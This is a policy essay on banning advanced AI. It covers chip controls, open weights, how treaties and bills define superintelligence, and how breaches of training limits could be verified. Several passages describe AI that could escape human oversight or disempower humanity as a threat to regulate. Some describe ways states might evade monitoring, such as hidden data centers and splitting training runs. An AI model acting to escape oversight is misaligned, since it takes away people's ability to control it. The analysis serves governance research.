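Some open-weight models already have dangerous abilities. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, one produced working attacks on several versions of a popular web browser for about $1,000 each. Software companies can fix weaknesses in a browser, but they can't remove the ability to find new ones from every copy of the model.

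A published model also gives a small developer a head start. Suppose a company used 10^25 FLOP to train a model and then published it, and someone could make it much more dangerous with another 1 percent of that computation. Under the same assumptions as before, 16 chips could do this in about six months, whereas training the original model on them would take about 50 years.

Chips still limit how widely people can use a published model. Someone with one server might run a few copies, but running millions takes a large data center. Governments that controlled chips could therefore make some kinds of misuse harder, such as running huge numbers of automated scams at once, but they could do much less about a danger that requires only one copy.

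Governments could also forbid companies to publish future models. American officials considered a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models. A ban would probably have to include China to make much difference.

### Will better methods make chip controls obsolete?

Scher and colleagues argue that governments can control AI development through chips because leading models need thousands of expensive, specialized ones. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also want to restrict large training runs, but they concede that better methods would "soon render any fixed threshold outdated". Critics of chip controls conclude that governments would build an elaborate system that works for only a few years.

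How soon it would stop working depends on the gap between what a hidden project can do and what a dangerous system requires. Suppose that a dangerous system needs G times as much computation as anyone could secretly carry out, and that efficiency improves by a factor of r each year. If the amount of hidden computation stays the same, the gap closes after ln G / ln r years:

| Gap today (G) | Efficiency improves 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 4 times a year |
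|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 100 times | 11 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 times | 23 years | 8 years | 7 years |

Nobody knows how large the gap is for superintelligence, and the time would be shorter if hidden projects also got more or better chips. Both sides can sound convincing because, as the table shows, chip controls could be useful for decades if the gap is very large and progress slows, but could be obsolete before governments finish setting them up if the gap is small and progress continues.

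A ban might slow progress, because researchers usually test new methods on many chips and companies would have less reason to look for better ways to train systems they can't legally build. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict the research itself. That would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because an idea can fit in a short paper or in someone's head. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that Soviet spies stole secrets even from the Manhattan Project.

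Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. To keep up with a threefold annual improvement, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 within three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, and the rule would apply to more universities and ordinary companies. Uranium inspectors never had this problem, because the amount of material needed for a bomb does not fall that quickly.

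It also matters whether a capability stays dangerous after others have it. A model that finds weaknesses in computer networks may do less harm if defenders have already spent two years using a better model to fix them. In that case, controls that only delay small developers are still valuable. But a system that could escape human control might be just as dangerous if someone built it ten years later, unless researchers had learned how to control it by then.

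For now, the case for controlling chips to stop the next leading AI system is fairly strong, because building one takes an enormous data center and equipment from a few companies. But the case is weak for using chip controls to keep people from using models like those already published.

In both cases, control depends on the suppliers' cooperation. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would require more of the United States than the NPT, which let it keep its own weapons, because the companies most likely to break the ban are American and already have most of the chips.

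## What exactly an AI ban would forbid

Even if governments agreed to control AI chips, they would still have to agree on which uses to ban. If the rule is vague, each government will tend to interpret it more leniently for itself than for its rivals. Suppose a treaty bans AI that is "far better than people" at scientific research, and experts score each system out of 100. State A thinks the ban starts at 80 and builds a system that scores 70. State B thinks it starts at 60, accuses A of cheating, and builds a system that scores 85 in response. Each government now believes the other broke the treaty first.

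The rule "no gas" left little room for such disputes, which helps explain why it held between the major powers in the Second World War while the limits on bombing collapsed. But a clear rule can still have loopholes. The 1899 ban covered projectiles that spread gas, and Germany got around it by releasing the gas from cylinders.

Countries can agree on a numerical limit and still disagree about whether one of them has exceeded it. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty limits the size of AI training runs, argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over interpretation. They cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, after American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. The estimates were probably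 too high, because the rock at the main Soviet test site carried the waves better than the rock at the American site in Nevada.

### Four ways to draw the line

A rule can define what it forbids by purpose, capability, input or use. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies mainly on purpose. It bans any toxic chemical unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Water companies can therefore keep chlorine, but an army can't put it in shells. This kind of rule doesn't need updating for each new chemical. Making the Soviet-designed Novichok nerve agents as weapons was illegal even before members added them to the treaty's lists in 2019.

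Purpose is a weaker guide to what to ban in AI because a single training run can produce a model that tutors children, writes software and helps hackers. A ban on trying to build superintelligence would miss a developer who built it by accident, and it might catch a company that builds ordinary chatbots but talks about superintelligence to impress investors.

A ban based on what an AI system can do targets what people fear, but it depends on tests that don't yet work well. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), small changes in how testers word a question can change the result a lot, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

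Suppose inspectors test 100 harmless systems and 5 dangerous ones, with a test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. They will flag 4 dangerous systems and 10 harmless ones, so most of their accusations will be wrong, and they will miss one dangerous system.

Which systems a ban would stop then depends heavily on who has to prove what, and Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that regulators will have to show that a system is dangerous, so he wants tests that would convince a skeptic, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make biological weapons. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed an AI treaty, want developers to show that their systems are safe. Their approach would stop more of the dangerous systems but also many harmless ones, because nobody yet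 knows how to prove that a system is safe.

A limit on inputs, such as training compute, is easier to apply because inspectors can check it before anyone builds the system. But the thresholds in Scholefield and colleagues' review differ by a factor of 100,000. The lowest is 10^21 FLOP, from Miotti and Wasil. The highest is 10^26 FLOP, from a Biden administration order that only required companies to report their training runs and that President Trump has since revoked. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100 chips would take about 42 minutes to reach the lowest threshold and about eight years to reach the highest.

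A compute limit could catch a harmless weather model if it is set too low, or miss a small model that someone later improves if it is set too high. Because training keeps getting more efficient, Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to review the limit, but other researchers think a review every couple of months might be necessary. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the computation used in the first stage of training or to include later training and running the model.

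Some proposals limit cruder inputs. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards against AI. The line is clear because construction sites are easy to recognize, but companies could keep training new models in existing data centers.

Rules on use can be the narrowest kind of ban. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons leaves nearly everything else legal. But a government could satisfy its wording by having an officer approve whatever the machine recommended. Lists of forbidden uses also go out of date when people think of new uses.

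Some of the uses that worry people most take place inside AI companies. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, calls for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Developers already use AI to write and test much of their code. A ban on all such help would be extremely broad, but a company could comply with a ban on fully automated research by keeping one person in the process.

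### The draft agreement

The text by Scher and colleagues combines several of these lines. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The text's first article forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". It also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it, because nobody knows how close a developer can safely get.

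Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a technology before it exists. They acknowledge that similar wording would be too weak for AI, since the protocol doesn't try to stop people from testing such a laser or making one by accident. The protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind. An engineer knows whether she is designing one, but an AI developer may not know what a training run will produce.

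The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under the draft, anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on quantities works similarly, because a factory owner who has far more of a poison than the business needs will struggle to claim a peaceful purpose. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained.

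| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

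The draft's limit on unmonitored chips supports the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that the 16 H100s it allows could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The earlier estimate of five years assumed slower arithmetic. Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, so the draft also specifies how to count operations at different levels of precision.

These limits would immediately restrict work on existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft would let people keep using those models but allow only small improvements to them.

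The research rules are harder to interpret. They restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that could evade monitoring by using scattered chips, and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

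Researchers often can't know in advance what else their methods will be useful for. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, began as a method for machine translation. A team that finds a cheaper way to train a system for reading X-rays might discover that it works just as well for chatbots. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen discovered it. But the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional, and far fewer people study bomb design than machine learning.

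The technical body would interpret the research rules and adjust the numerical limits. Its director could change a training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The limits could therefore keep up with technology only while the two main rivals agreed on them.

### How other texts define superintelligence

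In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. One of them, in a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, counted more than 800 prominent names among the signers.

Two national bills followed in 2026. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes their US bill. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate British proposal with its own definition.

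| Text | Systems it counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| US bill, test of general ability | Match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so |
| US bill, test of dangerous ability | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government |
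| UK amendment | Can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability |

These definitions cover very different systems. The US bill has the lowest threshold, since it would cover a system that matches people across many tasks. Most researchers would call that artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for something far beyond it. The sponsors' summary also leaves open whether "human performance" means an average adult's or a leading expert's. If it means an average adult's, some models already on sale might be illegal.

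A system needs to meet only one of the two American tests, and undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity, so a program that ran a damaging hacking campaign might qualify. The British amendment joins its three conditions with "and", so a system that could compromise national security but not escape human oversight would fall outside it.

Vague wording does more damage when the penalties are severe. Under the US bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Cautious companies would stay well within the legal limit, while reckless ones might bet that a jury would interpret it in their favor. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, so the definition of "advanced" would determine which work had to stop.

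ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would forbid developing, deploying, or operating a superintelligent system. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the bill would also monitor and restrict the precursors to superintelligence. That could let regulators act before a developer got dangerously close, but "precursor" could describe almost any large AI model unless the law defined it carefully.

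### Permission and delay

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would permit large training runs but require developers above a compute threshold to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government institutes would oversee developers and could pause a project if the risk was unacceptable. Because the threshold only determines which systems get audited, it can be less precise than the boundary of a ban. Deciding what risk is unacceptable would be harder, and two institutes could disagree.

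Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 would regulate and delay the most advanced systems without a general pause. Someone would still have to decide which systems must wait. Companies would have less reason to fight over every case than under a ban, though, because they would risk losing months instead of the product. But a delay protects people only if somebody uses the time to find and fix what is wrong, and a government might still let a dangerous system go ahead afterward.

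### Where the proposals stand

None of these texts is close to becoming a global ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft lacks political support, and the October 2025 statement has no legal force. At the United Nations in September 2026, twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but Aguirre reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

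Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on September 23, 2026. It would also make international agreements against superintelligence an aim of American policy. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

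Sobel introduced the UK bill on September 8. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek a treaty through Britain's presidency of the G20 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was the wrong approach. It was still considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, for November 13. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. On October 26, the Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to use a House of Commons debate to call for binding limits and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call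 for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company wants to train a system that designs drugs far better than any chemist but can't hold a conversation or write software. Scher and colleagues' draft encourages research on drug discovery, but training this system takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's limit. The company could apply for an exception, which the draft allows for medical technology, but either the United States or China could veto it, so a European company might need approval from both governments.

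The October 2025 statement would not cover this system, because it is superhuman in only one field. The US bill is less clear. Its definition refers to a broad range of "domains or tasks", and designing a drug involves many tasks, from predicting side effects to planning how to make the molecule. A court would have to decide whether those tasks were varied enough to meet the definition.

A ban on superintelligence would not cover narrow AI systems, which could still be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug-discovery program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Governments would therefore also need rules against misusing narrow systems.

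Suppose a developer trains 1,000 small models, each with a different specialty, and writes a program that divides work among them. Training each model takes 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the level that requires approval under the draft agreement. Training all of them takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the draft's limit. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes "an AI's parameters". Inspectors could argue that the models form one AI, and the developer could reply that they are 1,000 separate ones.

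The draft's research rules might not cover better ways of combining finished models, because their examples of restricted research include better training but don't mention such methods. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the restrictions should also cover methods that make models more capable when they run. Treaty negotiators could count the combined training of all models designed to work together, but this might also apply to an ordinary company that used several models in one product.

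A definition based on capability works better for systems that combine many weak models, because it applies however many models a system contains. But regulators would have to test the whole system, and a developer could wait until after an inspection to assemble it. It is also unclear how much a crowd of weak models could achieve. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move, though they gave him a hard game.

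The last case is a system that shows a forbidden ability only after its release. Suppose inspectors find nothing wrong in March, and the company starts selling the system. In September a user connects it to new software, gives it better instructions, and discovers that it can do something the law prohibits. The US bill addresses this by including systems that people could "easily" modify. But a modification nobody had thought of in March may be easy by September, once somebody has published the method. It is hard to say whether the company broke the law in March, in September or not at all.

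The British ban on operating such systems would at least require the company to switch it off. That would work if the system ran only on the company's own computers, but not if the company had published the weights. The draft agreement limits training in advance partly to avoid such surprises, though a model below the limit could still cause one. If monitoring found worrying abilities, the technical body could pause other training runs of the same type, but this would not affect copies already in use. A lower limit would reduce the risk but forbid more harmless systems.

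### Is a ban on AI like a ban on industry?

AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning people can use it in most parts of the economy and keep finding new uses for it. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on military AI to a promise to fight without industry. Because AI is so widely useful, the comparison applies to civilian life too. A country that refused to industrialize in the 1800s would have given up railways, cheap cloth and modern farm machinery as well as better guns. It would also have been vulnerable to neighbors that did industrialize. If an AI ban requires a similar sacrifice, few governments will agree to it, and even fewer will comply.

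The usual reply is that states have often banned one use of a general technology and kept the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the chemical industry keep making chemicals for peaceful purposes. States also banned laser weapons designed to blind people, but surgeons and supermarkets still use lasers. A 1977 treaty prohibits changing the environment as a weapon when the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, but farmers can still seed clouds to make rain.

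This is a good reply for bans on particular uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but it is much less convincing for superintelligence. Nerve agents and fertilizers are different substances, and a factory can make one without the other. Greater general ability is harder to ban separately because it also makes each new AI model more useful to ordinary customers.

Supporters of a ban can answer that people could keep the AI they already have. Scher and colleagues would allow companies to keep running existing models and building specialized ones. That is a smaller sacrifice than giving up industry, and closer to telling factory owners in 1900 that they could keep their machines but not build more powerful general-purpose ones. Still, the bans on poison gas, blinding lasers and CFCs never required states to stop improving an entire technology.

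Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to manage dangerous technologies and that the one they propose would sacrifice benefits. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify that loss. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will find the same rules absurdly broad.

The losses from a ban also depend on which version governments enforce. A ban on superintelligence, as the October 2025 statement describes it, would probably leave every current product legal. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be far easier to apply, but it would prevent companies from training a successor to any of today's leading chatbots.

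## Whether a breach could be detected

A limit on AI training deters a government only if others are likely to notice a breach. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. It is fairly easy for battleships and very hard for germs, largely because of the technology itself.

### What makes a technology hard to verify

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a dual-use technology matter most. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. A battleship's guns and armor set it apart from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks just like one that enriches it for bombs. The second, integration, is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors at a uranium plant learn little about a country's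 tanks, but inspectors at a shipyard may see other warships and valuable commercial designs.

When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to see more. When integration is high, they learn more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in silos: treaties limited them from 1972 | Warships: treaties limited them in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
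| **Hard to tell apart** | Uranium enrichment: states accepted international inspectors | Satellites that could attack other satellites: three rounds of talks failed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone", because states there need intrusive inspections but can't afford to allow them.

To test this, they listed the technologies that states have used since about 1760 as weapons or vehicles for weapons. They started from existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out things that can't be weapons on their own, such as engines and computer chips. That gave 24 technologies, which they rated high or low on each property. Some ratings changed over time, so there are 29 cases.

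States reached agreements on both technologies that had few uses and whose military uses were easy to distinguish from civilian ones. They also reached agreements on three of the six that had few uses but were hard to distinguish, and on many of the 16 that were easy to distinguish but had many uses. Of the five that were hard to distinguish and had many uses, only modern biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and nobody can verify compliance with it.

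Soviet missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets between 1964 and the early 1970s. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites. The two governments then agreed on missile limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the agreement to better spy satellites instead. Both changes probably helped, so we can't tell from this case how much distinguishability alone matters.

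Some of the ratings are also debatable. Specialized military units handle both chemical and biological weapons, and civilian factories everywhere use related technology. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology as having few uses, because its military role is narrow, but modern biotechnology as having many. If they had put chemical weapons in the dead zone too, the zone would have included the chemical weapons ban, one of the most thoroughly inspected bans in history.

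### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating only partly explains why arms control is rare, because a state that wanted to prove its innocence could let inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors would also learn things that could help their own side in a war.

Suppose state B could hide a banned weapon at any of its 50 bases. State A will sign a treaty only if inspectors have a 60 percent chance of finding the weapon, so they must visit 30 bases chosen at random. Inspectors also see the air defenses at each base they visit, and once A knows the defenses of 20 bases, it would rather attack than keep the treaty. B therefore can't safely allow the 30 visits A requires, so they make no deal, although both would be better off with one. If B could hide the air defenses at half of the bases inspectors visit, 30 visits would expose the defenses of only 15,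 and a deal would be possible.

Coe and Vaynman show that in their model, two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed any cheating and nothing else. This holds no matter how tempting cheating is, because a deal with such inspections would leave the military balance unchanged and save both states the cost of an arms race. The result assumes that the states can divide those savings in a way that satisfies both.

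By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programs to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

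A country may resist inspections to hide weakness as well as strength. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because inspectors would see how few supplies it had, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Battleships were easier to limit because spies could watch them under construction for years.

Germany had to accept inspectors after losing the First World War. British and French officials thought the system worked, but Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster, who found that inspectors often couldn't tell whether a machine was for military or civilian use. The country had 7,000 factories, and the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. An undefeated power probably wouldn't allow even that much access.

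The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between detecting breaches and protecting secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed continuous inspection of only one Soviet missile factory. Inspectors there could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type, without learning the design of the permitted ones.

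The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem extends to major disputes. But a trade-off present in failed talks may not have caused the failure. Domestic politics also matters. Vaynman's 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements between enemies possible.

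### Chemical and biological weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare any chemical weapons they have and any factories that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the treaty's organization in The Hague check the declarations. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 metric tons.

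A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand an inspection of any site at short notice. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, but it must then show in another way that it is complying. Chemical companies pressed for limits like this to protect their trade secrets. Despite several serious accusations, no member had demanded such an inspection by 2025.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system is much better at checking what states declare than at finding what they don't. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors later found gaps in its declaration. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The next year, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

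The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. In December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told its members that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of workers. Much of the program operated under cover of a civilian research organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned the program's scale mainly from defectors, beginning in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

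Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose commercial secrets and its defenses against biological attack without reliably catching cheaters.

The comparison with chemical weapons doesn't prove that inspectors would have stopped the Soviet biological weapons program. An army needs tons of nerve agent, but a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, so there may be no stockpile to count. The same equipment can also make vaccines or beer. Still, the Soviet program was so big that even modest inspections would probably have raised suspicions years earlier.

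### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that each government based its number on a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, not on science.

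If instruments recorded 10 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 30 percent chance of finding the test with three inspections a year and 70 percent with seven. If the Soviets held one test a year for five years, the chance of catching at least one would be 83 percent with three inspections a year and 99.8 percent with seven. Scientists can estimate these chances, but they can't say whether a 17 percent chance of missing all five tests is acceptable. That depends on how much the tests would help Soviet weapons designers and how bad it would be to have no ban.

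The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year allowed underground tests, so it needed no inspectors.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the disputes over a nuclear test ban. A state could in principle muffle an underground explosion, though nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favored the cheater, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to escape detection. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the evidence.

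Governments negotiating an AI treaty would likewise have to decide what size of secret training run that monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could treat every imaginable method of cheating as proof that the treaty was worthless. Some of their objections would be correct, which would make the others harder to dismiss.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

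A large AI data center is hard to hide. One with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts of power around the clock and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that other states can find most data centers this large from satellite images if the owners make no effort to conceal them.

That conclusion rests on a single study of a computer program that looks for data centers. In its sample, the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A data center with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's, and one with 100 chips has almost nothing that stands out. Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller data centers. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use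 more than 0.1 megawatts. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than public researchers, though nobody outside them knows by how much.

Tracking AI chips would help inspectors detect a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location, however. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. If inspectors monitored chip factories from the start of a treaty, they would mainly have to search for chips made earlier.

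If a state tries to conceal a data center, Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders can't rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. They compare eight proposals, four of which set a size above which training is forbidden. One comes from Miotti and new colleagues, and it is far more permissive than the proposal by Miotti and Wasil. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a hidden data center with 10,000 H100s would reach the four limits in very different times:

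| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 1 month |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 8 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 8 years |

A high limit is much easier to verify than a low one, because a cheater can exceed a low limit with so few chips that monitors may never find them.

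### What only the owner can show

Satellites can't show what a data center is doing. The same chips can train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next, with no visible change to the building. A monitor would need records of how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. As Daley points out, those records could also reveal how a company develops its models and how quickly a country could redirect its computing power in a crisis. Some data centers also serve intelligence agencies or the military.

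Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". They suggest that states regulate the use of AI instead of its possession, even though a breach might then be detected only after it had caused damage.

Their pessimism seems justified for most military AI, but less so for the largest training runs. Those runs happen at relatively few sites, and governments could separate them from more sensitive work. Governments could also make compliance easier to check by banning more. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers could have limited tanks between the wars by banning all motor vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the cost would have been enormous.

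Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching off a whole data center as the last resort when monitors can't tell what it is doing. Inspectors can confirm that the power is off without learning anything about the software. The broadest bans on training may therefore be the easiest to verify, though they also require giving up the most.

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has the opposite problem, because a state could prove its compliance only by showing rivals how it controls its nuclear forces. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work.

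### Inspectors, records and chips that report on themselves

Most of the recent proposals concern data centers that governments have already declared. The most familiar option is to send human inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor sites continuously. It also cites researchers who think the most demanding audits, which are meant to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

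Monitors could also repeat part of a declared training run to check that it produces the result the developer reported. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, even if the two sides don't trust each other's hardware. These records would provide evidence of what the chips did, but someone would still have to judge whether that activity was allowed. The method would not find undeclared chips.

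A more ambitious idea is to build chips that can verify how they are used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a small security processor to each AI chip. The processor could confirm that the chip had followed an agreed rule without revealing everything the chip had computed, or it could block work that broke the rule.

Each state would worry that its rival had hidden a weakness in the processor's design. They could design the processor together, or pass everything through two processors, one from each side, and shut the chip down if the outputs differed. Inspectors could also take random chips apart. If they tested one chip in every thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 0.1 percent chance if a cheater had compromised a single chip. Random inspections would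 therefore work better against secret training, which takes many chips, than against theft of a finished model, for which one compromised chip might be enough.

Restrictions on research are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes some advantages for inspectors, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance the field. But it predicts that AI will automate much of this research, which would leave fewer human researchers to interview or watch.

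Public researchers have shown that they can find large data centers and trace most chips to their owners, and nuclear and chemical inspectors have long experience inspecting industrial sites. But nobody has shown publicly that a complete monitoring system for AI would work against a determined government, and there is no public sign that the United States and China have tested one on each other's data centers.

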